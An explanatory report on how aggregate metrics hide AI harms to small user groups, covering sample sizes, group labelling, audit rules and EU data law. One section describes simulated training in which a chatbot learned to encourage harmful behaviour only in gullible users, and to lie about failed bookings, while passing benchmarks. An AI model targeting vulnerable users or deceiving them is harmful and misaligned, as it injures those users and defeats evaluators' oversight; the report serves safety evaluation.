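# Detecting Harms to Small Subpopulations in AI Evaluation and Monitoring

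## How an average hides harm to a small group

Developers usually judge an AI system by an aggregate metric, a single score such as accuracy or the share of harmful replies, averaged over all the cases in a test set or log. Each group of users affects that score in proportion to its size. A system can therefore score well even if it fails a group that makes up one percent or less of its users, and the score alone won't reveal the failure.

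*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 100 test cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong is 90% accurate overall but 0% accurate for group B. The usual remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each subgroup of users or cases that share an attribute, a situation or a type of request. Researchers have used it to show, for example, that five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers.

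Those groups were large and had names, but chat assistants also serve many small groups that have no name. Developers often train the language models behind these assistants for average performance across languages, tasks and users. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a model can perform well on average but poorly for rare users.

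### The arithmetic of the average

Let the harm rate of a subgroup be the share of its interactions in which some defined harm occurs. If subgroup g accounts for a share w of all interactions and has a harm rate h, the aggregate harm rate H is the sum of each group's share times its rate:

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

Each interaction belongs to exactly one group, so the shares add up to one. Suppose a developer ships an update that halves the harm rate for 99% of interactions and raises it fortyfold for the other 1%.

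| | Share of interactions | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Harmful interactions per million, before | Harmful interactions per million, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 4,950 | 2,475 |
| Subgroup | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50 | 2,000 |
| All | 100% | 0.5% | about 0.45% | 5,000 | 4,475 |

The aggregate falls from 0.5% to about 0.45%, so the update is an improvement by total count of harms. But 20% of the subgroup's interactions now cause harm, and the subgroup suffers 45% of all harm despite making up only 1% of the traffic. Under a release rule based only on the aggregate, such an update would pass unless the subgroup's harm rate exceeded 25.25%, the rate at which the aggregate returns to 0.5%.

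The same formula also limits how high a subgroup's harm rate can be. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so the subgroup's rate is at most H divided by its share of traffic. If the aggregate rate is 0.45%, a subgroup with 1% of traffic could still have a harm rate as high as 45%. In a subgroup with less than 0.45% of traffic, every interaction could be harmful.

Each group's share of traffic can also change. If half of the subgroup's traffic disappears because people give up on the product, the aggregate in the example drops again, to about 0.35%, even though the system has not become safer for anyone.

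### Three problems that people confuse

The update in the table causes *concentrated harm*, meaning that a small group has a high harm rate. An evaluator who knows which interactions belong to the group can detect the harm by analyzing them separately.

A *rare severe event* differs from harm to a small group because it can happen to any user. For example, an assistant might give a dangerous drug dose in one conversation in 50,000. If every user runs the same small risk, splitting the log by user group won't reveal the problem. The evaluator needs either a very large number of conversations or a way to provoke the failure on purpose. The score also needs to account for severity, because a plain harm rate counts a fatal answer the same as an annoying one.

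*Unrecorded membership* is a fault in the data that can accompany either kind of harm. For example, people do not report a mental-health crisis when they open an account. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found evidence of severe user vulnerability in roughly one in 300. They had to infer this from the conversations, using an automated tool built to protect privacy. Statisticians call such groups latent and have methods for fitting them to data, but Bi and colleagues caution that a fitted group is not necessarily a distinct population.

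Evaluators waste effort if they confuse errors concentrated in a small group with errors that occur at random. Collecting ten times as many conversations does little to detect harm to a group that nobody can identify in the log, and random errors can't be addressed by adding a demographic field.

### What a small sample can establish

Splitting the data makes the measured rates less precise, because each group has fewer cases than the whole and any rate measured on a sample is somewhat off. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. It rises with the number of cases and the size of the difference.

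A live experiment at Meta shows how quickly both get worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to attract more "Love" reactions and compared it with a baseline, on a million prompts each. Users left the reaction on 0.1% of the baseline's messages and 0.128% of the new model's, a difference of 0.028 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.037).

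Suppose the same rise had occurred in a subgroup that sent 1% of the prompts. The comparison would then rest on 10,000 prompts for each model, and the interval would be ten times as wide, from about −0.07 to +0.12 points. A test of that size has about a 9% chance of detecting the rise. A finding of "no significant difference" from it would be close to worthless as reassurance. (Even these figures are probably kind, since Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent, and one person may send many.)

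Large harms are much easier to detect. In the worked example, 100 labelled conversations from the subgroup would contain about 20 harmful ones, compared with at most one expected at the old rate. Such a harm goes unnoticed because nobody has checked the subgroup. But checking many subgroups produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every 100 subgroups in which nothing is wrong will seem to show a difference by chance.

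### A training run that targeted 2% of users

The worked example assumes that an update can badly harm a few people while working well for the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration, in simulation, that ordinary training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. The paper studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on approval from its own users, such as thumbs-up clicks, instead of the judgments of paid annotators.

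The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment with a second language model, which played the users and rated every reply from 1 to 10. To simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the researchers retrained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

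The most relevant environment is *therapy-talk*, in which a user brings a personal problem to a therapy chatbot. Its twelve topics include drinking, gambling, theft and violence. The chatbot receives the user's message and notes on their age, occupation, history, habits of thought and character traits. The researchers divided these users into two kinds. The chatbot can get positive feedback from "gameable" users by harmful means, because they want to hear that their drinking or gambling is fine and reward replies that say so. Their notes include traits that suggest gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The other users' notes suggest independence, and their simulated feedback rewards sound advice. The researchers intended no other differences between the two kinds.

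When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while behaving appropriately with the other 98%. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect faded at smaller fractions. Training pushes up average approval, which is the same weighted sum as before. A model that encouraged everyone would lose approval from the 98%, but a model that can tell the users apart gains approval from the 2% without losing any from the majority.

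In one transcript from a run with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asks whether a small hit would help him get through his shifts. His notes describe someone who depends on the chatbot's guidance, and the model urges him to take it. When the notes instead describe the traits of a non-gameable user, the model does not encourage him to take it.

#### How the model told users apart

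The model may have identified gameable users from the word "gullible" in the notes, so the researchers ran follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one set, they removed the notes and left only the wording of the message. When the wording made the difference fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the wording gave few clues, it struggled with a single exchange but managed with two. The researchers also gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them. The model then made many mistakes, with harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

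One variant marked gameable users by giving them red as a favourite colour and the rest blue. The model learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because an explicit warning that a user is gullible makes a safety-trained model behave more cautiously at first. Evaluators choosing which groups to examine could therefore miss the harm, because the trait that triggers it may not be on any list of protected or vulnerable groups. However, half the users in these runs were gameable, so the results do not establish that a model would find such an arbitrary cue if only 2% of users were gameable.

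#### Whether standard benchmarks noticed

The researchers ran the trained models through two public tests of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user) and one of toxic language. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. This is partly because the benchmark prompts contain none of the cues that set off the behaviour. But the missing cues cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores often barely moved even when every user in training had been gameable. The benchmarks also consist of quiz questions and unfinished sentences, which are a poor test of whether a chatbot will encourage a gambler.

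Judging the model's replies on the training conversations themselves worked better. Another language model, used as the judge, recognised the overt encouragement in therapy-talk but often missed subtler steering when the chatbot helped with bookings or advised on risky choices. On milder topics such as overspending, it did not count encouragement as harmful unless it also had evidence that the user was gullible.

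Neither obvious fix worked reliably. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even though it improved some benchmark scores. Filtering out conversations that a judge found harmful helped in some environments, but in the booking environment it replaced one deception with another. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all.

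### What later work has confirmed and limited

The researchers simulated all the users in this study and deliberately made some of them gameable. The study shows that this kind of training can cause concentrated harm, but it does not measure how often this happens in products.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the environments and trained eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a different training method and making half of the users gameable. Selective exploitation appeared again, but its extent varied by setting. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in general advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to the therapist's role, which seems to make larger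 models cautious, and to a tone that only hints at a wish for approval, which gives them something to exploit. Most of the safety benchmarks again failed to predict the harm. These results limit the 2024 finding, since they show that size and safety training can protect users in some settings. However, like the 2024 study, this one relied on simulated feedback, and it did not test a small minority or a frontier-scale model.

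Evidence from real users supports the claim about incentives more strongly than the claim about targeting. In Meta's experiment, the model with the most weight on Love reactions gained 28% more of them but scored lower on the developers' own measures of helpfulness and safety. It also learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart when they sign off. The share of its replies with the word "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The gains in Love reactions were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of use and not by the vulnerability of the user, so the results don't show whether a small group fared badly.

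Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found severe cases of each in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Williams and colleagues had simulated this reward pattern, and this study found it in real data, but an observational study cannot show that training on such ratings would lead a model to target vulnerable users. The pressure to please users has also affected products. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines assistants that target vulnerable customers in pursuit of a hidden sales goal.

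### The order of the work

To find harm concentrated in a small group, an evaluator must first choose which groups and harms to examine, work out how many cases each group needs, and collect them, often by building tests because ordinary traffic supplies too few. The evaluator can then estimate each group's harm rate, search for groups that nobody thought to name, and score the system by how it treats the worst-off. Once the system is in use, the search continues through monitoring. Finally, someone has to interpret any differences found and decide what to do about them.

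## Choosing the groups and harms to examine and identifying who belongs to each group

Evaluators make some of their most important choices before the first test case. Two teams can examine the same assistant and reach different conclusions because one counted dangerous answers and the other counted needless refusals, or because one reported results for a group of forty people separately and the other included them in an "other" category. Barocas and colleagues worked through these choices using face recognition as their running example, and most of them also arise for chat assistants.

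### Who decides, and what kind of study to run

A developer's own staff can test a system before release, inspect its components and fix what they find. Outside researchers and journalists usually see only its inputs and outputs, often after launch. But people may trust outsiders' findings more, and outsiders may notice a failure that the developer missed. Many of the well-known evaluations came from outsiders, perhaps because companies rarely publish their own. In either case, the people in the group being studied may have no say, and Barocas and colleagues stress that some of them may not want the evaluation.

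The evaluator also has to decide whether the study is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory study is a search for places where the system may be failing. In a confirmatory study, the evaluator tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to rule out other explanations for any difference, which can be difficult. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems, the systems missed true matches more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the institute noted that the gap might reflect differences in the time between the two photographs in each pair. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

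For small groups, it makes sense to start with an exploratory study of many groups to find those that may be harmed, then test the few most important cases in a confirmatory study on fresh data. The list has to be short because a confirmatory study needs enough data on every group in it, in roughly equal amounts, and ordinary traffic does not provide that for a group with 1% of users.

Evaluators can deal with other influences on performance, such as the gap between photographs, in three ways. They can use data that mirror real use and accept that they won't be able to separate some causes. They can hold the influence fixed, which is simple but may hide the failure. For example, poor lighting hurts face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the difference. Or they can vary the influence across its whole range in every group, which gives the clearest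 answer but needs the most data. Similarly, testing a chat assistant only on tidy, single-message questions could miss failures that affect people in distress, who may write in fragments over many turns.

The source of the data limits all of these options. Existing datasets are cheap but often contain few members of small groups. Material from the web can fill some gaps, though the people in it have rarely agreed to be included. Logs from the deployed system reflect real use but may not record who belongs to which group. Recruiting people directly solves most of these problems, but it costs much more and requires more work from people who may already be at a disadvantage. Recruitment can also exclude the people it is meant to reach. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved systems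 for people like them.

*Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built their own from the official portraits of parliamentarians in three African and three European countries. Lighting and pose were fairly constant across the portraits, but the study did not account for age, hairstyle or glasses. All three systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

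### Ways to define a group

Race, sex, age and disability are common starting points, partly because an AI system's failures can compound existing disadvantages. These attributes are also hard to define and identify. Race and gender are social categories whose boundaries shift between countries and periods, and official records may differ from how people describe themselves. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by grouping people by an observable trait, such as skin tone in a photograph, but the results may not hold for race.

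Combining attributes finds failures like the one in *Gender Shades*, but the number of groups grows quickly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from six attributes: three with two values each, gender with three, ethnicity with nine and nationality with twelve. If a test set of 10,000 cases covered those groups evenly, each would have about four cases. In a group with a single case, the measured accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

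Language and dialect are easier to observe because they are usually visible in the text, and the differences between groups can be large. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), collects much of the evidence. In one 2023 experiment, translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. People who mix languages in one sentence, or write one language in the script of another, are harder to assign to a group, and most safety evaluations leave them out.

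An evaluator can also define a group by situation, such as being in a mental-health crisis, in debt or under 18. These groups often matter more for a chat assistant than demographic ones, because the assistant gives advice, and how much harm bad advice does depends on the user's situation. Many situations are temporary, so it often makes sense to classify each conversation or month of use rather than each person. Someone who asked about recipes in March and about payday loans in May belongs to the in-debt group only in May.

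Disclosed vulnerability is narrower, covering only people who have told the assistant about their situation. An evaluator should count them separately from people in the same situation who haven't mentioned it. An assistant that recommends a high-interest loan to someone who has just described their debts has mishandled information it had. If the person never mentioned debt, the developer has to ask whether the assistant should have checked first. A single harm rate for "people in debt" mixes these two failures, which need different fixes.

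A list of named groups will miss some harm, as the favourite-colour experiment showed, but it is worth making because it can use what people already know about who tends to get hurt.

### Which errors count as harm

A safety system can fail a group by treating harmless speech as dangerous, which Sabadin and colleagues call over-flagging, or by letting real danger through, which they call under-protection. Earlier research found an example of over-flagging: tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. The 79% figure for translated prompts is closer to under-protection.

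Evaluators who measure only one type of error can reach a badly wrong conclusion. If a filter understands nothing in some language and therefore flags nothing, its false-positive rate (the share of harmless messages that it flags) is zero for that language. Speakers of that language then seem to get the best treatment, even though the filter misses every threat against them. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found a similar problem. The language that a system understood worst could look the most fairly treated if only false positives were counted.

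Their results also show that average performance can improve while performance in the worst-served languages does not. More capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in nine of the languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew with capability. The study used public test suites for hate speech, so it does not show how the same systems would handle grooming or scams.

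For a chat assistant, the equivalent pair might be "gave advice that could injure the user" and "refused or deflected a request that it should have answered". Making the assistant more cautious about self-harm could reduce the first harm and increase the second for the same people.

The evaluator must also choose whether to count harmful conversations or the people harmed. Suppose a subgroup of 1,000 people has 10,000 conversations, and 200 of them are harmful. The harm rate per conversation is 2%. If each harmful conversation involved a different person, the assistant harmed 20% of the subgroup. If ten people had all 200, it harmed 1% of the subgroup, and those ten had an average of 20 harmful conversations each.

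The way the evaluator expresses a difference between groups also affects how large it looks. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. Non-binary people face ten times the risk, but the difference may sound modest when stated as nine percentage points. Reporting accuracy instead of error makes the disparity harder to see, because 99% and 90% both look like good scores.

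Testing twenty groups for five harms requires a hundred comparisons, each of which can produce a false alarm. A confirmatory list should therefore favour pairs of group and harm where the harm would be serious and someone can explain how the system might cause it.

### How small groups drop out of the results

An evaluator can list a group and still leave it out of the report, most simply by merging it with others. Suppose five groups each make up 1% of users, and an assistant harms one of them in 20% of interactions and the other four in 0.5%. If the evaluator merges all five into "other", the category has a harm rate of 4.4%. That is high enough to prompt a closer look, but it doesn't show which group is at risk, and adding unaffected groups to the category would lower the rate further.

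Minimum cell sizes can also hide small groups. Analysts often refuse to report a group with fewer than, for example, 50 cases, because the estimate would be noisy and a very small cell can reveal who is in it. In a random test set of 2,000 conversations, a group with 1% of traffic has about 20, so it would go unreported. Noise and privacy are good reasons not to publish a percentage, but weaker reasons not to look at the conversations. A harm rate of 20% would produce about four harmful conversations among those 20, and someone could read all four.

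Some people are missing from the evaluator's data altogether. A face-identification system can identify only faces that another program has already detected. If the test set contains only detected faces, the evaluation leaves out the people whom the detector missed. Similarly, an evaluator who samples only long conversations with a chat assistant could miss the people the assistant serves worst, if they give up after one reply.

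A fairness measure can also leave out small groups through its formula. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise a measure by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and requires the result to stay below a limit ε:

share of population × |group's performance − overall performance| < ε

The weighting is used because gaps in small groups are hard to estimate. But performance here runs from 0 to 1, so no gap can exceed 1. If ε is 0.01, any group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes automatically, even if the system is wrong about every member.

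The measure can also discourage developers who want a certificate from collecting more data on a small group. Suppose a system is 15% accurate for a group and 85% accurate overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its contribution is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 and the system passes. If the developer collects more cases until the group makes up 20% of the data, and neither accuracy changes, the contribution rises to 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 and the system fails.

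### New York City's 2% rule

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit by an independent auditor. Auditors categorize applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the combination of the two. They calculate each category's selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward, and divide it by the rate of the most-selected category to get an *impact ratio*. The law does not require auditors to examine age, disability or language.

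DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets an auditor exclude any category with less than 2% of the audit data from the impact-ratio calculations. The department added this exception in the final version, after public comments on an earlier draft. The published results must still give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division. Summaries of the law often omit these requirements.

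The rule includes an illustrative audit of 2,571 applicants that shows what is at stake. These are five of its fourteen combined categories, with each one's share of applicants added:

| Category | Applicants | Share | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
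| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

An auditor could leave out the last three rows. The final row has the lowest ratio of all fourteen categories and the only one below 0.8, which US federal agencies generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. But the auditor would also have a fair statistical reason to omit it, because if the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have risen to about 0.90.

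The 2% threshold is a share, but the reliability of an estimate depends mainly on the number of people. In an audit of a million applicants, the rule lets an auditor skip a category of 19,999 people, even though its selection rate would be very precise. Another example in the rule covers 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Those four make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for them. A minimum count would fit the statistical argument better.

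Auditors do use the exclusion. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that they justify it by calling the numbers too small for meaningful analysis, and lists American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants among those disadvantaged. The paper overstates when it says the law systematically excludes these groups, because the text allows the omission without requiring it and still requires the underlying rate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that the exclusion is in the implementing rules, not the statute, so the department could presumably change it without a new law. It also recommends that every audit state its rule for keeping or dropping groups.

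It is less certain whether employers publish the required rates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because compliance reviews were inaccurate.

According to a note under the tables of the illustrative audit, the auditor left out another 250 people whom the tool assessed but whose sex or race was unknown. That is six times the number of Native American and Alaska Native applicants.

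### Establishing membership when nobody recorded it

Asking people is usually the best way to find out whether they belong to a group, especially when official records conflict with how they see themselves. But some people won't answer, and those with the most to fear from disclosure may be the least willing, so missing answers are unlikely to be random.

A developer can ask a random sample of users whether they belong to a group, request permission to link their answers to their conversations, and leave everyone else unlabelled. This gives an estimate of how common the group is and a set of reliable labels for checking other methods. If the group makes up 1% of users, though, a survey with 5,000 replies would find only about 50 members.

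Where asking is impossible, analysts sometimes infer membership from a name and address. The best-known method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts for where the person lives. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds of membership = odds from the surname × (how likely members are to live in the area ÷ how likely non-members are)

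Suppose 10% of people with a person's surname belong to a group, so the odds that the person belongs are 1 to 9. If members are nine times as likely as non-members to live in the person's area, the odds become even, a 50% chance. The method assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to address. It also depends on public statistics about the group, so it can't identify people in debt or in crisis.

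For those groups, the conversation may be the only evidence of who belongs. The study of Claude conversations in the previous section inferred vulnerability this way. Some users state their situation and others only hint at it, so an automated reader will miss some members and wrongly include other users.

The objections to inferring group membership go beyond accuracy. Barocas and colleagues warn that treating a visible trait as the mark of a group can stigmatise people, and that labelling them raises its own ethical questions. New York City bars the use of inferred demographic data in bias audits. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) tells employers who lack demographic records to use other employers' data or test data instead.

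### How wrong labels shrink a real gap

Suppose an assistant harms 25% of a group's members and 5% of everyone else, a gap of 20 points. An evaluator labels some users as members, but only half of those labelled are members. The harm rate among the labelled users is 15%, halfway between the two true rates. If nearly all the users without the label are non-members, their rate stays at about 5%, and the evaluator sees a gap of about 10 points.

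The general formula needs two quantities. Let π be the share of labelled members who really are members, and ω the share of people labelled as non-members who are in fact members. If h₁ is the true harm rate for members and h₀ the rate for everyone else, then:

- rate among labelled members = πh₁ + (1 − π)h₀
- rate among labelled non-members = ωh₁ + (1 − ω)h₀
- measured gap = (π − ω)(h₁ − h₀)

Even a good labelling method can be wrong about half the people it identifies as members of a small group. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 users belong to the group, and a tool recognises 90% of members and wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members. It correctly labels 900 people and wrongly labels 990, so about 48% of its labels are right. If the group had 30,000 members, about 97% would be right. An evaluator who checked a tool on a large group could easily trust it too much on a small one.

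| Labelled members who really belong | Harm rate among labelled members | Measured gap (true gap: 20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 20 points |
| 75% | 20% | 15 points |
| 50% | 15% | 10 points |
| 25% | 10% | 5 points |

(The table assumes that ω is close to zero.)

Halving a gap also roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. An evaluator who relies on inferred labels may therefore find "no significant difference" because of errors in the labels.

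If the evaluator knows how often the labels are right, they can divide the measured gap by π − ω to get the true gap. To estimate π, they could ask 200 randomly chosen labelled users whether they belong to the group. If 100 said yes, π would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 57%. A measured gap of 10 points would correspond to a true gap of roughly 18 to 23 points, not counting uncertainty in the harm rates.

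All of this assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to harm, which is a risky assumption for conversations. Suppose 100 users are in crisis. Sixty say so plainly, and the assistant harms 5% of them. The other forty only hint at it, and the assistant misses the hints and harms 40% of them. The true harm rate is 19%. A labelling tool that also misses hints would find only the first sixty, so the measured rate would be 5%. Dividing by π − ω would not correct this, because everyone the tool labelled as in crisis was in crisis. If the tool relies on a language model similar to the assistant, the two could well miss the same people.

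Mistakes in identifying group members can also exaggerate a gap. Members are easiest to identify from addresses where many of them live close together. If those areas also have worse housing or slower internet connections, the members identified may fare worse than the rest of the group.

### Whether to hold the labels at all

All of these calculations need someone to record, or guess, facts that people may prefer to keep private. The strongest argument for doing so is that leaving these facts unrecorded doesn't protect people if the system can already tell them apart. The therapy chatbot in the previous section could often identify susceptible users from their wording alone, but without labels its developer could not have seen which users were at risk. Members of a small group also have few other ways to show that they are being harmed, because they may never meet or notice that their bad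 experiences have something in common.

The case against recording group membership is also strong, especially for small groups. A file that marks who is transgender, undocumented or suicidal is dangerous if it leaks or if a government demands it, and a row of 17 people may be enough to identify each of them. Barocas and colleagues note that the mere existence of an evaluation dataset with group labels can do harm. The labels could also end up in the product, where they would resemble the notes that helped the therapy chatbot pick its targets.

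The European Union has recently loosened its rules on using sensitive personal data to test AI for bias, with conditions. Its data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those for hiring or education. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the exception into a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models, which would include an ordinary chat assistant.

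The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension by calling bias detection a substantial public interest. It gives the example of scoring tools for permits and licences, which can shut certain groups out of public services. The extension was a central concern of the joint opinion that two EU data protection bodies adopted in January 2026, according to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. The Commission had proposed to allow processing that was "necessary", and the Council and Parliament then tightened this to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi remained critical, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists special category data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards.

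Article 4a sets six conditions, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* reproduces in full:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
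- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

For systems outside the high-risk category, and for companies that only use high-risk systems, the processing must also address biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension does not require any of them to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but lawmakers postponed this duty until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

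Sex, age, language and debt are not special categories of personal data, so an evaluator can study those groups under ordinary data protection rules. A label such as "in a mental-health crisis" would probably count as health data, which is a special category, even if the evaluator used a program to infer it from a conversation.

Two of the conditions are especially awkward for small groups. Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop companies from pooling their few cases and from giving the labels to independent researchers. Under the deletion rule, a developer who fixes a problem may have to collect the labels again to check whether a later update has brought it back.

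Much of the conflict is about how many people to label and how long to keep the labels. An evaluator rarely needs a permanent label on every user. When people are willing to disclose that they belong to a group, a few hundred paid volunteers can consent to label themselves, which can produce better labels than inference. This won't work for people in the middle of a crisis, who shouldn't be interrupted with a recruitment form. For them, the least intrusive choice is probably a tool that reads conversations automatically and reports only totals, although this makes it harder to check whether its individual labels were right.

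## How much data a small group needs

An evaluator who can tell which cases belong to a small group still has to decide how many to collect. With too few, the evaluator can mistake a serious harm for chance variation, or see harm where there is none. The number needed depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

### The formula for comparing two harm rates

Suppose the evaluator judges n conversations from the group and n from other users. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true harm rates. A rate measured on n independent cases varies from sample to sample with variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate samples add. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one, is therefore:

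SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the usual 5% level, the evaluator declares a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces such a gap only 5% of the time. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short about half the time, so power would be 50%. Raising power to 80% requires a true gap another 0.84 standard errors wide. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of cases needed in each group:

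n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term reflects how many false alarms and missed harms the evaluator will accept. The second is the noise in the two rates, which is greatest when they are near 50%. The last term usually matters most because the gap is squared.

To tell a 10% harm rate from a 5% one, the evaluator needs about 430 cases in each group (7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025). If the smaller group makes up 0.5% of traffic, the evaluator must draw about 86,000 conversations at random to get that many cases from it, unless they can oversample the group.

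*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) also subtracts a tolerated difference from the gap before squaring it. If the evaluator would accept a gap of two percentage points and wants to show that the real gap is larger, the calculation uses only three of the five points, and the requirement rises to about 1,200 cases per group.

These figures can easily be too low. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* says that the most common error in two-group studies is assuming too large an effect. If an evaluator plans for a 10% harm rate and the true rate is 8%, the chance of detecting the difference between groups is about 43%, instead of the planned 80%.

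The formula also treats every conversation as independent, although several may come from one person. For patients treated in groups, *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, typically from 0 to 1. With five conversations per user and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the evaluator needs about 780 conversations from 156 people.

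### Counting the cases that matter

Some measures use only part of a group's data. A measure of missed medical emergencies, for example, can use only conversations that contain an emergency. If one in ten of the group's conversations contains one, 430 usable cases require 4,300 conversations.

Singh and colleagues show the effect with a model that predicts whether Americans earn more than $50,000. It takes about 855 people in total to detect a nine-point gap between white and Black people in the share predicted to be high earners. It takes about 1,379 to detect an 11-point gap in the share of actual high earners correctly predicted to be high earners, even though that gap is larger.

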